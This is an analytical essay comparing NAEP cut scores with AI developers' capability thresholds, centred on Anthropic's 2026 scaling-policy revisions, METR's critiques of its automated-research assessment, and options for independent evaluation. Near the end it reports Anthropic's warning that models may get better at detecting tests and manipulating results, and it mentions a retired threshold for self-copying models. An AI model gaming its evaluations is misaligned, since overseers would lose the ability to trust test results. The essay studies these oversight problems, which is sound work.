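A NAEP level has a description and a cut score, while an AI threshold often has only a description. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough below the threshold. Its reasons were that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for its Board to approve each one. These are good reasons, but the change leaves more to the judgment of whoever assesses the argument. For example, in a 2026 system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the second, and held this view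 "with some uncertainty".

### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Staff judgment was decisive in February 2026, when Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold then in force, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic decided that it had not, but conceded that ruling out that capability required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

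METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic reached its decision. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show it lacked the ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

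Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

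Even a correct count would have been little help in judging the risk, because fifteen people who each see a 45 percent chance that the model can do the job would give the same answers as fifteen who each see a 1 percent chance. METR also pointed out that the survey stated that its purpose was to rule the threshold out or in, and that a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed these employees hard. In 1992, ACT's records likewise showed nobody trying to make NAEP's judges change their ratings, but some judges still felt coerced.

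METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. METR relied partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. This evidence is useful, but some of it became available only after Anthropic had released the model.

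METR was also uncertain whether the threshold covered the right danger. A model might speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating AI research, if it ran experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research.

### A definition that changed twice before Anthropic met it

Anthropic rewrote its policy later in February, and its new threshold for automated research included dramatic acceleration as well as full automation. The text described AI compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress in AI abilities or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress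 is steady or slowing.

The current definition compares the pace of progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has observed without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling in pace, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, more computing power and better methods together normally bring a ninefold improvement in a year, so twice the pace would bring two years' improvement in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

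Anthropic then came so close to the threshold that reasonable people disagreed about whether it had crossed it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 gives about a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. That difference is far too small to settle how dangerous the situation is.

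METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought they had, based on METR's published findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion and had not seen the unredacted report.

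On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company's explanation that it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count expected acceleration. Waiting for proof would be risky, since by the time test results show faster progress, the research that caused it is already finished. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecasts because it has not published enough of them.

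### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

Anthropic's February rewrite also changed what a threshold commits the company to do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

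The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are mostly in its recommendations for the industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked, improve what had not and make its decisions more transparent.

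Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, or when all its competitors have strong safety measures.

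This is a serious argument, but it also means the promise is weakest when competition is strongest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes growing criticism of Anthropic from an AI safety community that the company once counted as its closest ally.

Anthropic can still pause when its policy does not require it, and at the end of November it announced a delay of about six weeks for its next model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes this as a delay to the model's release. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports more specifically that Anthropic moved the start of the model's main training from November to January. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the delay could be longer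 if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The delay shows that a company can pause without a binding promise, but outsiders had no rule from which they could have predicted it.

OpenAI has changed its policy too. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the same revision, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical threshold extremely high.

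### What the law requires of outside evaluators

GovAI says company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit the California law and the EU Act's code of practice. It kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

The California law, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but it does not require them to use such evaluators. The EU code is voluntary, though signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Under the 2025 text, companies that sign agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this testing if a model is about as safe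 as one already assessed, or if they search for suitable evaluators and find none.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation that would go further. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them, including required risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside companies with access like that of employees.

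### Descriptions, tests and lines

None of these policies, reviews and critiques draws a comparison with NAEP, so the lessons below are an inference from two separate histories.

In 1992, the NAEP descriptions stopped matching the cut scores because editors rewrote the descriptions after the judges had finished rating. An AI threshold can have a similar problem when its text describes one thing and the evidence measures another. The text that applied to Opus 4.6 concerned the full automation of entry-level research, but the survey asked employees for a forecast about the next three months. According to Anthropic, some of them were thinking of an easier or different threshold. A later change of wording can also create a mismatch. An estimate of how much AI tools speed up research might have counted towards the threshold before July 2026, but under the new wording it is not enough if overall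 progress is steady. After such a change, someone has to check the old evidence against the new text, which nobody did for NAEP.

Another lesson from 1992 is that the same judges can set very different cut scores for different kinds of question. The evidence on automated research at Anthropic varied similarly during 2026.

| Evidence | What it suggested |
|---|---|
| Tests of autonomous work, Opus 4.6 | No longer hard enough to rule the threshold out |
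| Survey of 16 employees, Opus 4.6 | Not met, after follow-up with five of them |
| Anthropic's August assessment of the pace of progress | Below a factor of 2 |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private figures | 1.97, so plausibly met by July |
| Anthropic's expectations of future models, November | Met |

These results are not strictly comparable, because the models, dates and definitions differ. But anyone who could choose which to rely on could largely choose the answer. The two ways of meeting the current threshold can also give different answers. According to Zinner, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its researchers, but announced the next day that it had met the threshold through expected acceleration.

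One protection is to say beforehand which results would count. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds when designing an evaluation rather than debating them during it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before or after the test. A similar rule would have helped in 1997, when the Governing Board changed its science cut scores after seeing the results and never explained how it decided what was reasonable.

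### Evaluators, deadlines and habit

In 1991 the Board did not acknowledge the final report of the evaluators it had hired. Anthropic has treated METR much better. It let METR publish its objections to the Opus 4.6 assessment without redactions, and METR expected the company to correct its account of the survey. But Anthropic could have vetoed that review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the same right over METR's October review of another part of its August report. Anthropic made no redactions to that review either, and METR expected different terms for future work.

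Anthropic was less restrained when the evidence was commercially sensitive. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable for a dangerous technology, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence.

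Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that the company itself has judged to be over the automated-research threshold. The company therefore decides whether the review is compulsory. Its November determination concerned expected progress, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies before a particular model crosses the line. The policy asks reviewers to state their disagreements, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to answer them or to change course. (The company also asks its own model for an opinion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review by Claude of the assessment of misalignment risk.)

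After a negative evaluation, NAEP's achievement levels remained on a trial basis, with no deadline for improving them. Anthropic's rules for outside review have a similar weakness. The company calls the practice an experiment and says it may later require reviews to finish before the Board and the Trust consider a report, but it gives no date. It has set dates for other work. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a target of 1 January 2027 for building an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026.

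A company can also drop a provisional AI threshold quickly. Anthropic's first policy included one for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help, partly because the company wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the danger. In 2024 it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that led to more testing but no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically, because it had concluded that abilities at that level did not justify them. NAEP's trial label has lasted because nobody had to act, but Anthropic could end its provisional threshold without an outside evaluation.

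The lesson about familiarity applies to AI evaluation methods as well as thresholds. Researchers who use AI models to grade other models often use a statistic called kappa to check how well the graders agree, and call a value above 0.61 "substantial." *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that this label comes from behavioural research with human raters and has no special authority in AI evaluation. For scores that decide whether a model may be released, it proposes a stricter minimum of 0.80 on a related statistic, which is also a choice but one made for a stated purpose.

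Anthropic's factor of two could become familiar in the same way. Anthropic's policy explains what a doubling means but does not derive the number from an estimate of harm. Laws that build on company frameworks may make such numbers harder to question, much as No Child Left Behind spread the word "proficient" without settling what it should mean.

### Where the comparison fails

NAEP results don't decide anything about a student, but a company whose model crosses an AI threshold may have to spend heavily, restrict the product or delay it. The developer therefore has a strong reason to find that the model is below the threshold, and the employees who make that judgment know the possible consequences. A delay can sometimes benefit a company. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay, though a company can hardly count on investors to reward every delay.

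The possible harm is also much greater. If NAEP's cut scores are wrong, people may misjudge schools and choose bad policies. If a developer misses a crossing, it may release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Suppose that safeguards cost C, that a missed crossing would cause harm H, and that the safeguards would prevent the harm. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the safeguards are worth their cost when

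p × H > C, or p > C / H

If the harm would be 100 times the cost of acting, the company should act once the probability exceeds 1 percent. It cannot make that decision from a survey whose lowest answer is "less than 50 percent." METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people enter any number. An AI developer usually should not give similar weight to setting a threshold too high and setting it too low, though a NAEP panel could reasonably do so with a cut score.

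This is one reason a developer may treat a threshold as crossed when it only "cannot rule out" the ability, as OpenAI did with Astra. Such a safety margin would make little sense for a test meant to report how many students can read well.

Developers also have far less data. In 1992 NAEP had results from thousands of students in each grade, so analysts could calculate how students at any cut score did on each question. A developer has only a few generations of models, and perhaps none exactly at the threshold. Even Anthropic's baseline for the fastest sustained progress may cover only three generations. Anthropic also warns that models may become better at detecting tests and manipulating the results, which the Board did not have to worry about with fourth-graders.

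An AI developer writes the threshold, builds the model, collects most of the evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The Board, by contrast, did not teach the students it judged or sell anything that depended on their scores. The usual complaint about NAEP, that a policy board overruled technical experts, is therefore less relevant to AI than the fact that the Board and NCES were at least separate. An AI developer's experts work for the company whose product they assess.

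The most important difference is probably that AI thresholds change more easily than NAEP's. Most of NAEP's main cut scores date from 1992. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework from May 2024 to April 2026. Some of this revision is healthy, because the technology changes quickly and a bad definition should not last for 34 years. But frequent changes make it hard to tell whether a model is below a threshold because it is less capable or because the company has moved the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a leading developer to change or find a way to ignore a threshold that a model crosses in a way that seems harmless, but to act on an obvious danger even if a model is technically below the threshold.

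Anthropic's record partly supports this. It published its changes with reasons, and it still declared the threshold met four months after the July revision. That counts against the suspicion that it would keep rewording the definition to avoid meeting the threshold. But Anthropic made the April and July revisions to a threshold that applied to itself, and no outside body had to approve them.

### Changes that would cost little, and others that would cost more

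The easiest improvement would be for a developer that changes a threshold's wording to assess its models under both the old and the new text for one reporting period, much as NCES could apply a new NAEP cut score to earlier years. The developer could usually reuse most of its evidence, though it would have to repeat surveys that asked about the old definition. If a model met the old threshold but not the new one, readers would know that the revision had changed the result. The drawback is that a dual assessment could make an obviously mistaken old definition look more important than it is.

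Publishing dissent would also take little effort. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have said that five of 16 employees did not at first choose the lowest answer, then explained what happened in the follow-up. Readers would have learned more from this than from a statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Employees might answer less candidly if colleagues could identify them, so a company with a small team would have to publish only totals. A company should also put the disagreement next to its conclusion, because far fewer people saw NAEP's footnotes about its critics than saw its percentages.

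Expiry dates take more work. A finding that a model is below a threshold could lapse after six months unless the company renews it with fresh evidence, and a temporary rule could end on a stated date. This would prevent the drift that kept NAEP's levels on a trial basis for decades. But deadlines can lower the quality of the work. Anthropic used to require a full assessment at least every three months and extended the interval to six because teams were running frequent tests instead of improving their methods. Thresholds could also have fixed review dates, with changes in between only to correct errors. That would make it harder to revise a threshold for convenience, though people would still disagree about what counts as an error.

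Independent evaluators would address more of the problem than any change to a company's own reports, but only if somebody other than the developer chose them and guaranteed their access. Anthropic's current rules partly do this, since reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company and the Trust must approve them. A regulator could go further by appointing the evaluators and removing the developer's right to veto what they publish, while allowing narrow redactions for security. But more people would then have access to dangerous or valuable information, and Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this work. Evaluators with official power would also need rules. The Board accused its evaluators of acting politically in 1991, and a developer could make the same charge against an evaluator it did not choose.

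The remaining option is a default that takes effect after a negative evaluation. The 1994 law had no such default, so NAEP's levels stayed in use whatever the evaluators found. For AI, a rule could require a developer to treat a model as over the threshold if an independent evaluator finds the evidence inadequate. Applied automatically, this rule would have imposed safeguards on Opus 4.6 that neither METR nor Anthropic thought it needed, because METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low.

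A better version would give the developer a short, fixed period to supply more evidence, with basic safeguards in the meantime. The full consequences would apply only if the evaluator still could not agree with the developer's conclusion. The evaluator could use outside evidence, as METR did. Some harmless models would still face delays, and competitors under weaker rules might gain from them. Anthropic gave this competitive problem as its reason for dropping its own promise to pause. Such a default would therefore work best as a law that applies to all the leading developers.
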